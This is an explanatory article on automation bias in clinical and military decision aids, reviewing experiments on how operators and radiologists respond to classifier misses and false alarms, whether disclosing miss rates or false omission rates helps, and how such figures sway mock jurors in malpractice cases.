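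| | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a true alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed when the alarm was rightly silent | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with the alarm's mistakes | – | 35% | 5% |

Misses affected only reliance. Students whose alarm often missed failures still responded at once when it sounded, but they watched the gauge closely and caught 95% of the failures it missed. False alarms affected both reliance and compliance. Students whose alarm gave false alarms responded more slowly to true ones. They also steered worse while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure.

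One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and so reduce overall trust more. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made both kinds of error equally noticeable to 68 people monitoring simulated drones. Both kinds then reduced trust by similar amounts. People complied more with an aid prone to misses and relied more on one prone to false alarms, as the theory predicts. But noticeability may not explain everything. In an earlier experiment, 60 students searched blurred images for a digit and were told after every trial whether they had been right. When a quarter of the "target" cues were wrong, the students did not measurably rely on the "no target" cues, although 90% of those were right. The two results are compatible if false alarms also weaken reliance, but less than misses do.

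These operators had much more reason to be alert than a radiologist does. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the alarm missed 80% of failures, the screen showed students after each trial whether they had responded correctly, and the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect, though not how often. The classifier in the running example misses 10% of positives, and the radiologist may never learn about those misses.

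### Cancers the software did not mark

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when available evidence contradicts it. When a classifier misses a cancer, the contradicting evidence is on the image in front of the radiologist.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the effect in ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without software and then, six weeks later, judged the same 60 with software that marked suspicious regions and scored them. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers (ten of the 14) without the software but only 39% (between five and six) with it. The full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

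Readers also looked less. On the missed cancers, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with the software, compared with 0.47 without it. That is a small change. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without any marks, and over 25 seconds the difference is less than one fixation. Detection fell by almost half, so reduced searching probably isn't the whole explanation. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. (The same article says that fixations on the missed cancers were also shorter, but the researchers' abstract reports shorter fixations for the false alarms.)

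With the software, readers called back fewer of the 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked, and specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%. This suggests that readers were not simply following the software's marks. That may be partly because low scores beside the marks reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the software had marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there when working alone, but only two did so with the software.

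Alternatively, the software may have made readers less willing to call back anyone. In a Swedish experiment with software from the same company, radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% when they had its output, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Such a general shift would lower detection of cancers the software missed, even if readers were not responding to the absence of a mark in particular. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that eye movements changed only when the software was wrong. Both effects may have contributed to the 32-point fall.

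Researchers had seen similar drops before. In 2004, Alberdi's group compared two sets of mammogram readers, one using an older generation of software and one without it. Where the software had missed a cancer, readers without it were right 46% of the time and readers with it 21%. These were different people, so differences in skill could explain some of the gap. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes an operator's failure to react as one example of over-reliance.

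A more recent experiment in Rhode Island removed that problem by having the same radiologists read 90 chest X-rays both with and without advice. The researchers supplied the advice but told the radiologists that it came from an AI program with an AUC above 0.85, a figure that gives no miss rate. On four X-rays with lung cancer, the advice was "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without advice and 33% with it. They missed 21% when the advice also included boxes around suspicious regions on other X-rays. The boxes may have left them more attention for the rest of the images, but the version with boxes always came last, so practice could also have helped. The analysis covered only five radiologists and four false "normal" results, so these percentages are rough.

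### Tests with far more misses than practice

In the test set used by Taib and colleagues, 40 of the 60 women had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. The software classed 20 cases as negative, and 14 of them (70%) were cancers. In the five European screening studies compared earlier, fewer than two in 1,000 cleared examinations were cancers, so a radiologist who trusts a negative result in ordinary screening is nearly always right.

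The 39% applies only to women whose cancer the software misses, and doesn't measure how often it misses one. In the running example, the software misses ten of the 100 patients with the condition. A radiologist who performed like the median reader would catch seven of those ten alone but four with the software, so three patients would go undiagnosed because of it. But the software may also help the radiologist find more of the 90 patients it flags. If a radiologist working alone would overlook ten of those, and the flags led the radiologist to find all ten, the software would add a net seven diagnoses.

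Evidence from practice suggests that the gains can be larger than the losses. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was higher in the group whose radiologists used AI, and interval cancers were no more frequent. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, cites another *Radiology* study, published a week after the eye-tracking one, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. Neither result rules out automation bias, which can lower detection of the cancers the software misses even while total detection rises.

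A test with many errors could also make the bias look smaller than it is, because readers who keep noticing mistakes may stop trusting the software. Some researchers try to prevent this by building readers' trust first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The ratings covered several categories, so the incorrect ratings include both misses and false alarms.

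Other studies have found weaker effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* mentions a Milan study in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist read each mammogram after either software or another radiologist had given a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from software. Radiologists may therefore be more willing to contradict a program than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with software (80.8% against 85.0%) because its first opinions included more false alarms.

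### Rare targets are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. It occurs without software, but a classifier can make it worse by changing how common the condition is in each group of scans.

In the running example, sorting raises the prevalence from 1% to 8.3% among the flagged scans and lowers it to 0.11% among the unflagged scans. The lower prevalence alone could make a radiologist who reads them less likely to spot the ten misses.

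Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes an editorial in which the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe wondered whether readers would overreact to the higher prevalence of cancer in the scans that remain after triage. If 0.4% of women have cancer and software removes half of the examinations, the prevalence in the rest only doubles to 0.8%. Readers who behaved as if it had risen much further would probably catch more cancers and call back more healthy women.

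The Swedish experiment suggests how large such shifts could be. Its radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and caught 81% of the cancers without software. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had caught 61% of the same cancers. Specificity was lower in the experiment, at 67% compared with 98% in screening. The comparison is imperfect because the original radiologists could see the women's biopsy history and reported symptoms, and those in the experiment could not.

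The NHS readers also examined a set with a high proportion of cancers, so the 71% they caught alone may be higher than they would catch in routine screening. Automation bias might therefore lower their detection rate by less in practice than the 32 points measured in the test. Measuring the loss directly would require software that misses cancers at a natural rate, and thousands of examinations to yield a few misses.

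### When the software gives no answer

If wrong output misleads people, a developer could have the software withhold doubtful predictions and leave those decisions to a person, which computer scientists call selective prediction. Most evaluations of it are simulations, which assume that a person who gets no prediction decides as well as someone without the software.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician chose treatments for nine patients described in writing, all with severe breathing trouble. Pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease can each cause such trouble, alone or in combination, and each has its own treatment. The clinicians had no software for the first three patients. For the other six, a program scored the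 likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. Half of the clinicians saw every score. For the rest, the program showed only its correct scores and replaced the wrong ones with the message that it "defers to you".

The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong score. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the total withheld, to make the test more realistic. A real program would have to guess which of its scores were wrong. These are the results for the conditions on which the program was wrong or withheld its score:

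| | No software | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, about 11 more went without it than when clinicians had no software, which was about the same increase as when the program showed a wrong score. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen a partial recovery and overlooked the change in the type of error.

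One possible reason is that clinicians took the missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had to tick a statement before continuing that warned that the program might or might not have classified the condition as present. The displayed scores may also have drawn attention to the other two conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia has an explanation for the breathlessness and may not look for heart failure as well. This could also explain why withholding worked better in an earlier wildlife conservation experiment, cited by Jabbour and colleagues, in which people saw either all of the software's output or none of it.

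Clinicians who had never used decision-support software at work accounted for most of the increase. Their false-negative rate rose by 13 percentage points when the program withheld a score, compared with 2 points among those who had used such software. The second group may have learned from experience how to interpret a missing score, but they were also older and more often physicians. The researchers did not test the difference between the two increases for statistical significance, and they acknowledge that clinicians are under less pressure in an online survey than on a ward.

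It is reasonable to treat a missing flag as good news, because an unflagged patient's risk is lower. But an unflagged scan can look the same whether the software cleared it, could not classify it or never processed it. The version of the classifier with an "unsure" band passes 1,500 scans to a radiologist, and six of them are from patients with the condition. That is 1 in 250, compared with 1 in 1,855 for the scans it clears. A radiologist who treats the unsure scans as if they had been cleared underestimates their risk about sevenfold.

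### Can operators learn the rate on the job?

An operator who isn't told the miss rate might still work it out from experience. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) divides this skill into sensitivity, which means noticing that one system is more reliable than another, and calibration, which means estimating reliability accurately. An operator can have sensitivity without calibration, for example by knowing that a new version is better but not whether it misses 2% or 20% of patients.

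When a condition is rare, the main obstacle to learning the miss rate from experience is that misses are infrequent. The classifier in the running example misses ten patients in 10,000 scans. At 50 scans a day, an operator would need 200 working days on average to encounter ten misses, even if someone reported every miss back. By chance, the tenth miss could come after anywhere from about 4,800 to 17,000 scans. If five radiologists share the 10,000 scans that a hospital does each year, each of them needs about five years to encounter ten misses.

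Most operators will form an opinion long before then. After 500 scans, about 61% of them would have encountered no misses, and they could easily conclude that the software never misses anything. They would also have dealt with about 50 false alarms.

A gradual decline is even harder to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that could lose 5% or 10% of its reliability without warning. If an aid fell from 90% to 85% correct, an operator would see 15 errors per 100 cases on average instead of 10, but an unchanged aid would also make 15 or more errors about 7% of the time. In an editorial on the NHS study that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues used to good software may overlook changes after an update.

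Operators may fail to notice that an AI's labels are wrong even when they get plentiful feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients each. A supposed AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. They treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

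In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 68 for one group and 47 for the other, and again gave it more often to the patients with the favourable label.

The labels influenced which evidence the physicians collected. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 19 recover, but treated only 17 of the others and saw 12 recover. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups, but a physician who remembered how many patients recovered and forgot how many were treated would think the label was right. Radiologists who look less closely at unflagged scans similarly collect less of the evidence that could show that the software is wrong.

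The experiments were not about misses, and the disease was invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge they could use to check the labels. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system could be reasonable in that situation. They had not told participants whether anyone had validated the system, and many probably assumed that someone had. But unlike radiologists, the physicians saw the outcome for every patient within seconds.

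In real triage, operators learn of many misses only by catching them. A radiologist who carefully reads 10,000 unflagged scans and catches seven of the ten misses among them finds one in about every 1,400 scans. If the same radiologist comes to trust the software and catches only four, they find one in every 2,500. The classifier hasn't changed, but it now seems almost twice as good to the radiologist, which is a reason to trust it even more.

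## What changes when operators are told?

A developer who has counted the misses can spare operators this slow way of learning by giving them the figure. Several experiments have tested whether that helps, but they did not all give people the same figure. Some researchers disclosed a system's overall reliability, some its miss rate, and some the chance that a particular result was wrong. Others described the kinds of case it got wrong. In the running example, the four messages would be:

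| Message | Running example | What the operator still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | Right on 90% of scans | How the errors divide between misses and false alarms |
| Miss rate | Misses 10 of every 100 patients with the condition | How common the condition is |
| Chance that a negative result is wrong | About 1 in 900 cleared patients has the condition | Whether this patient is typical |
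| Kinds of case missed | Missed 6 of 20 patients with dense tissue and 4 of the other 80 | How common the condition is in each group |

People can respond differently to each message, so a result for one doesn't carry over to the others. Most of the experiments measured trust or reliance, and few counted how many of the system's misses people caught.

### Early experiments on military aids

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) summarises an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) on combat identification, which means telling friend from foe before firing. Participants had an aid that was always right when it labelled a soldier as friendly, but a soldier it labelled as "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Wang and colleagues told half of the participants the positive predictive value, the chance that an alert is right, and told the other half nothing.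 Disclosure had a positive effect on both trust and reliance. The closest equivalent for a triage operator is the false omission rate, because both figures describe a result that the operator already has.

A follow-up by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of displaying that figure, such as a pie chart and a random mesh. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report on a Canadian defence project, appears to describe the same experiment. People told targets apart better when the display showed reliability as a graphic that degraded, and relied on the aid more appropriately when the figure was part of the main display instead of separate from it. How the figure is displayed therefore matters, but every participant saw it in some form, so these results don't show what happens without it.

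Other researchers disclosed overall reliability. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 pictures with an aid. Those who then learned how many errors the aid had made in total rated it more favourably than those who did not. In 2016, Walliser's group found that people working with four drones used their target-recognition software more appropriately, and performed better, when they knew how often the software was right.

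The evidence on miss rates was less encouraging. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people that software monitoring a set of gauges caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults. Neither trust nor performance seemed better than in an earlier study whose participants weren't told this, though a comparison across separate studies is weak evidence. Du and colleagues compared three kinds of figure in one task because it was unclear whether the kind of figure or the kind of task explained the mixed results.

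### Three ways to describe the same detector

The 60 participants, all university students, had two tasks in each ten-second trial. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, for up to 10 points, and reported whether a person appeared in any of four drone photos, for up to 5 points. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, and each switch took half a second. A detector sounded an alarm when it recognised a person in the photos and otherwise stayed silent.

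A threat appeared in 15 of every 50 trials. Each student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a better one. The weaker detector missed two threats and raised 11 false alarms, while the better one missed one threat and raised four false alarms. One group of students learned the detectors' overall reliability. Another learned the predictive values, which are the shares of alarms and of silences that are correct. The third learned the hit rate (the share of threats detected) and the correct-rejection rate (the share of safe trials in which the detector stays silent). The researchers explained how to calculate the figures, had each student work through an example until the answer was right, and kept the values on the screen throughout.

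| Figures given (weaker detector; better detector) | Silent trials left unchecked | Total score per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability: 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 10.58; 12.15 |
| Alarms right: 54%; 78%. Silences right: 92%; 97% | 84%; 91% | 10.97; 12.22 |
| Threats detected: 87%; 93%. Safe trials left silent: 69%; 89% | 38%; 60% | 9.93; 11.38 |

Students who knew the predictive values relied most on the detector's silence. They and the students who knew the overall reliability scored higher than those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. Almost all the difference in scores came from the joystick task. The three groups detected threats about equally well and reported similar levels of trust.

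Du and colleagues conclude that designers should not simply present hit and correct-rejection rates. They explain that students needed to know how common threats were to use those rates to judge when to rely on the system, and nobody had told them. A student who mistook the 69% for the chance that a silence was right would also have checked more often than necessary. The students given these rates might have done better if the researchers had stated the prevalence or used counts, which usually help people reason about such figures.

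#### More reliance, fewer misses caught

Du and colleagues treat reliance as best when it matches the share of silent trials in which silence is correct. By that standard, a student who knows that silence is correct in 92% of them should check the other 8%. But the student can't tell which trials those are. If all silent trials look alike, it makes sense to check either all of them or none, depending on whether the likely benefit of a check justifies the effort.

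Checking the photos when the detector was silent earned points only if it had missed a threat. The weaker detector missed a threat in 2 of 26 silent trials. Finding the threat earned at most 5 points, so a check gained at most 0.38 points on average. The students who knew the hit rates scored about one joystick point less per trial than those who knew the predictive values. If their extra checking caused that gap, each check lost them at least a point, and the best policy was never to check when the detector was silent. The predictive-value group came closest to this policy, which fits their higher score, but even they checked too often.

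The same behaviour could be harmful in a job where a miss has worse consequences. The students had to decide whether to check the photos before seeing them, so they were as likely to check a miss as a true negative. With the weaker detector, the students who knew the predictive values checked about 16% of silent trials, so we would expect them to have checked about 16% of the missed threats. We would expect those who knew the hit rates to have checked about 62%. There were too few misses for this difference to change overall accuracy noticeably.

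If a hospital told radiologists that 99.9% of negative results are right, they might therefore work faster and catch fewer of the classifier's misses. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the misses do. Every group in the experiment was given a figure, so the results show that some figures work better than others, but not that giving any of them is better than giving none.

### A mine detector with two settings

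Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, did include an uninformed group. Seventy people, recruited from a Canadian university community and with an average age of 20, searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines. Half of the images contained one, which the researchers had inserted digitally. In two blocks of 100 images, software drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. It was right on 83% of images in both blocks, but its errors differed:

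| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 50 images without a mine | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) |
| Misses among 50 images with a mine | 11 (22%) | 5 (10%) |
| Negative results that were wrong | 11 of 55 (20%) | 5 of 43 (12%) |
| Rectangles that were right | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |

Everyone learned that the software was imperfect, that its false-alarm rate could change, and what each kind of error looked like. Before each block, only the informed group learned which setting was in use. They also heard what percentage of false alarms to expect and that the software might detect "fewer" or "more" mines as a result. They therefore got a number for false alarms but only a vague indication of misses.

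The printed script also describes the percentages as shares of all trials, although they apply only to images without a mine. False alarms occurred in 6% and 12% of all trials. The script also lists its alternatives in an order that pairs the higher false-alarm rate with "fewer" mines, although the software found more mines at that setting (45 compared with 39). The order may be a misprint, but if the researchers read the script as printed, they told the informed group the opposite of the truth about misses.

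Informed participants trusted the software more (p = 0.04), but the effect was modest and explained about 6% of the variation in trust between participants. Trust did not differ measurably between the two settings, so people did not seem to mind whether the software's errors were misses or false alarms.

Disclosure also affected how willing people were to report a mine. Knocton and colleagues measured this with a score that is zero when a person misses mines as often as they report ones that aren't there, and positive when they miss mines more often. The uninformed group scored 1.12 when the software raised fewer false alarms and 1.01 when it raised more, so they were more willing to report a mine in the second case. The informed group scored 1.12 and 1.09, a difference that was not statistically significant.

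Knocton and colleagues see the informed group's steadiness as an advantage, because mines were equally common in both blocks and the software's setting was no reason to report more of them. That is reasonable if the operators' initial bias was right, but both groups were reluctant to report mines even though half of the images contained one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best bias score is zero. If a miss is worse, for example because a missed mine could sink a ship, the best score is below zero. In either case, the uninformed group's small shift toward reporting more mines was an improvement.

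Disclosure did not measurably improve participants' ability to distinguish images with mines from those without. Together, participants classified 84% of images correctly in their second block without the software, and 81% and 82% with it. The software alone classified 83% correctly. If participants' errors had been unrelated to the software's, an ideal combination of the two would have been right about 92% of the time. Some images were probably hard for both, so the best achievable accuracy was lower, but participants' accuracy did not improve at all with the software.

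The participants were novices and got no feedback on their answers during these blocks. A trained sonar operator might recognise more of the software's errors and make better use of its error rate. But Du and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2017 experiment by Fletcher's group. Although rings on a simulated sonar display showed how likely each signal was to be a target, they did not seem to improve people's overall ability to distinguish targets from noise.

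### Describing where the system fails

A single performance figure for all cases can change how often operators check the system's output, but they can't use it to decide which cases to check. A description of the kinds of cases the system handles poorly can help them decide.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this idea in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, with 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. They told participants how well the AI performed on particular groups of cases. These descriptions could raise the combined accuracy of people and AI by helping people recognise the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. None of the tasks was triage, but the approach would apply directly to a warning about dense breast tissue, provided the operator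 can see which patients have it.

More information doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 US family doctors and internists about an imaginary tool called MedAssist. The doctors read about a 33-year-old woman who might need either an antidepressant or a referral for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some read five sentences on how the hospital used the tool and which patient records it drew on. Others read ten, which also covered where the tool came from, the data used to train it and its AUC.

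The extra sentences did not significantly change the doctors' confidence or how much they thought the tool had improved care. Doctors given more information agreed slightly more strongly that they were confident in their decision, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes. In an exploratory analysis, the amount of information did not measurably affect whether doctors would treat or refer the patient. Doctors who had already used AI or knew it well rated the tool's contribution to care 0.35 points higher, though the survey can't show that their experience was the reason.

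The result provides little evidence about the effect of disclosing misses, because the longer text included an AUC but no miss rate. The survey also measured opinions and choices in an invented case, so it can't show whether the decisions became more accurate. The researchers approached 10,000 doctors, and the 420 who took part may have been unusually interested in AI.

### Radiologists who knew the AI's accuracy

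In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested what professionals do after a much fuller briefing. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients, with and without an AI that gave the probability of each abnormality. Before starting, every radiologist saw measures of the AI's performance on different conditions and 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. Because everyone had this briefing, the experiment can't show its effect, but it shows what errors remain afterwards.

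The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. When radiologists could see its output, their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the output helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

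Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of a reader who combines all the evidence correctly, and found two errors. First, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted their answers, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own had a weight of 0.88, when both should be 1. In the running example, a negative result should divide the odds of disease by nine (the specificity of 90% divided by the miss rate of 10%). With a weight of 0.26, it would divide them by only about 1.8.

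The radiologists' second error was treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and the AI gives a 30% chance of disease. That is high compared with the average patient, so the radiologist becomes more worried. But the AI has probably detected the same shadow. If it usually gives a much higher probability for patients with such a shadow, 30% is a reason to worry less. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while the ideal reader would have lowered them.

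The second error matters more for disclosure. A radiologist who only gave the AI too little weight would still adjust their judgment in the right direction and could not be worse off for seeing its output, but one who also counts the same evidence twice can adjust it in the wrong direction. Radiologists would not learn of this risk from a miss rate or a false omission rate. The harm was also concentrated among uncertain predictions, so a hospital that shows radiologists uncertain scores may need to tell them how often patients with similar scores and similar visible signs had the condition.

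Average results hide large differences between radiologists, about 48% of whom improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Martin that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more. An operator may therefore benefit from knowing their own miss rate, which only the hospital can supply, as well as the software's.

### What to do with a negative result

None of these experiments gave people a rule for acting on the figure. A rational operator with a negative result first has to decide whether to check the case personally. The answer depends on four quantities: the false omission rate (r), the share of the classifier's misses that the operator would catch (s), the harm prevented by catching one (H), and the cost of checking a case (C). Checking is worthwhile if

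r × s × H > C.

The product r × s is the net false omission rate. In the running example, a reader would catch seven of the ten misses among 8,920 cleared patients, or one for every 1,274 scans checked. Checking every cleared scan is worthwhile only if catching a miss is worth more than 1,274 checks.

The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. At that speed, finding one of the classifier's misses would take about 59 hours. The researchers paid $7.50 to $13 per scan, and at $10 per scan, finding one miss would cost about $12,700. That could be worth spending to find a curable cancer but not a harmless cyst.

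Readers who check the cases a classifier would clear also raise false alarms. In the Mirai data, among the mammograms that Mirai would have cleared at the 0.20 threshold, radiologists read about 604 mammograms and needlessly called back 41 women for each cancer they caught.

#### Which cases to check

An operator who knows only the overall miss rate has no reason to check one negative result rather than another. Checking a random tenth of the cleared scans finds about a tenth of the misses that a full check would find. This can help estimate the miss rate but does little for the patients.

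A breakdown by kind of case allows a better choice. Suppose that a fifth of all patients in the running example have dense tissue, that the specificity is 90% in both groups, and that readers catch 70% of the misses in each:

| | Cleared patients | Misses | Chance that a negative is wrong | Scans checked per miss caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tissue | 1,788 | 6 | 1 in 298 | 426 |
| Other tissue | 7,132 | 4 | 1 in 1,783 | 2,547 |
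| All | 8,920 | 10 | 1 in 892 | 1,274 |

Suppose the hospital is willing to do up to 1,000 checks to catch one miss. An operator who knows only the bottom row should check nobody. An operator who knows the first two rows should check the patients with dense tissue, and can find 60% of the catchable misses by reading 20% of the cleared scans. The classifier, patients and readers are the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from telling the operator where the misses are. Six misses are too few to firmly establish the difference between the groups, so the developer would need more positive cases before anyone relied on this breakdown.

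Symptoms can serve the same purpose. With this classifier, a patient with a 10% risk before the scan still has a risk of about 1 in 82 after a negative result. At the same catch rate, operators would catch one miss for about every 117 of these patients they check, so a hospital that considers a catch worth 1,000 checks should have all of these scans read.

#### When to overrule the classifier

After looking at the scan, the operator has to decide whether to overrule the negative result. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a person should act when

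chance of disease ÷ chance of no disease > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss.

If missing the condition is 200 times as bad as a needless follow-up, the operator should follow up anyone whose odds of having it exceed 1 to 200. A typical cleared patient in the running example has odds of about 1 to 891 and needs no follow-up. If the operator sees a sign that multiplies those odds by ten, to about 1 to 89, the patient should have a follow-up despite the negative result.

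Operators need the factor of ten to be measured on scans the classifier has cleared, which developers rarely do. A shadow that is ten times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones may be weaker evidence of disease once the classifier has cleared the same scan. It could also be stronger evidence, if the classifier is known to overlook that kind of shadow.

The same problem arises when the operator also sees nothing wrong. In the Mirai data, radiologists and the software tended to miss the same cancers. About 1 in 970 women cleared by both had cancer, but someone who assumed that the radiologists' misses were independent of the software's would expect about 1 in 2,100. Telling operators the actual rate would spare them a calculation they are likely to get wrong.

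### The missing trial

No researchers in these experiments told working operators the miss rate of a system they used in their jobs and then counted how many of its misses the operators caught. Kim and colleagues surveyed practising doctors about a hypothetical tool. Agarwal and colleagues recruited professional radiologists but briefed all of them on the AI's accuracy. Du and colleagues compared the figures most directly, but their participants were students, who lost five points for each missed threat.

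A randomised trial in a hospital could settle the question, but it would have to be large. Suppose radiologists who don't know the miss rate catch 70% of the classifier's misses, and researchers want to detect a rise to 85% among those who do. They would need about 120 misses in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At ten misses per 10,000 scans, that means about 240,000 scans, more than twice the number of women in the MASAI trial. The trial would need even more scans because each radiologist reads many of them, so the results are not independent. Researchers would also have to follow up the cleared patients to find the misses that nobody caught.

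Comparing all four messages with no message would require five such groups, or about 600,000 scans. Researchers could use fewer by secretly adding known positive scans to the queue, if the hospital had a safe way to remove them before anyone acted on them. But adding too many would make the condition seem more common than it is, and radiologists search differently when they expect to find something.

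## Who is blamed for a miss when the error rate is known?

An operator may also hear the miss rate cited in court after a patient is harmed. Diagnostic errors are involved in 71.3% of malpractice claims in US radiology, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. Payments in radiology cases averaged about $344,000 between 2010 and 2025. If a classifier also read the scan, lawyers on either side may want to tell the jury how often it is wrong.

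### What 1,334 mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, who also led the study of Mirai's false omission rates, tested the effect of such figures in a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, describe the participants as 1,334 English-speaking adults living in the US. Each read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682). They then answered one question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

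Some participants read a version without any AI. In the other versions, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it. Some participants also learned an error rate. If the AI had missed the abnormality, this was a false omission rate of 1%. If the AI had found it, this was a false discovery rate of 50%, which means that half of the AI's alarms are false. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the shares who sided with the patient:

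| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, 1% false omission rate stated | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% false discovery rate stated | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had found the bleed than when there had been no AI (p = 0.01). Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* calls this an "AI penalty". It disappeared when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. When the AI also missed the bleed, its use alone made no clear difference, but telling participants the 1% figure cut the share siding with the patient from half to about a third.

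Disclosing the error rates shifted the cancer results in the same direction, but by only 7 and 6 points. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce gaps that large roughly one time in four. The experiment therefore shows that disclosure had an effect for the bleed but provides only weak evidence of one for the cancer. The researchers suggest that participants may have judged the two conditions and their outcomes differently.

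The penalty fits an old observation about juries. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality they can see for themselves. If an AI found the bleed, jurors have another reason to think that anyone competent would have found it too.

### Should a low false omission rate excuse the radiologist?

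Jurors who heard the 1% figure were lenient, perhaps because they thought that a bleed must be very hard to see if such a reliable AI missed it, or that a radiologist can reasonably trust a negative result that is right 99 times in 100. The researchers favour a third explanation, that hearing about an AI's mistakes makes people more tolerant of human ones. Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think AI is "magic".

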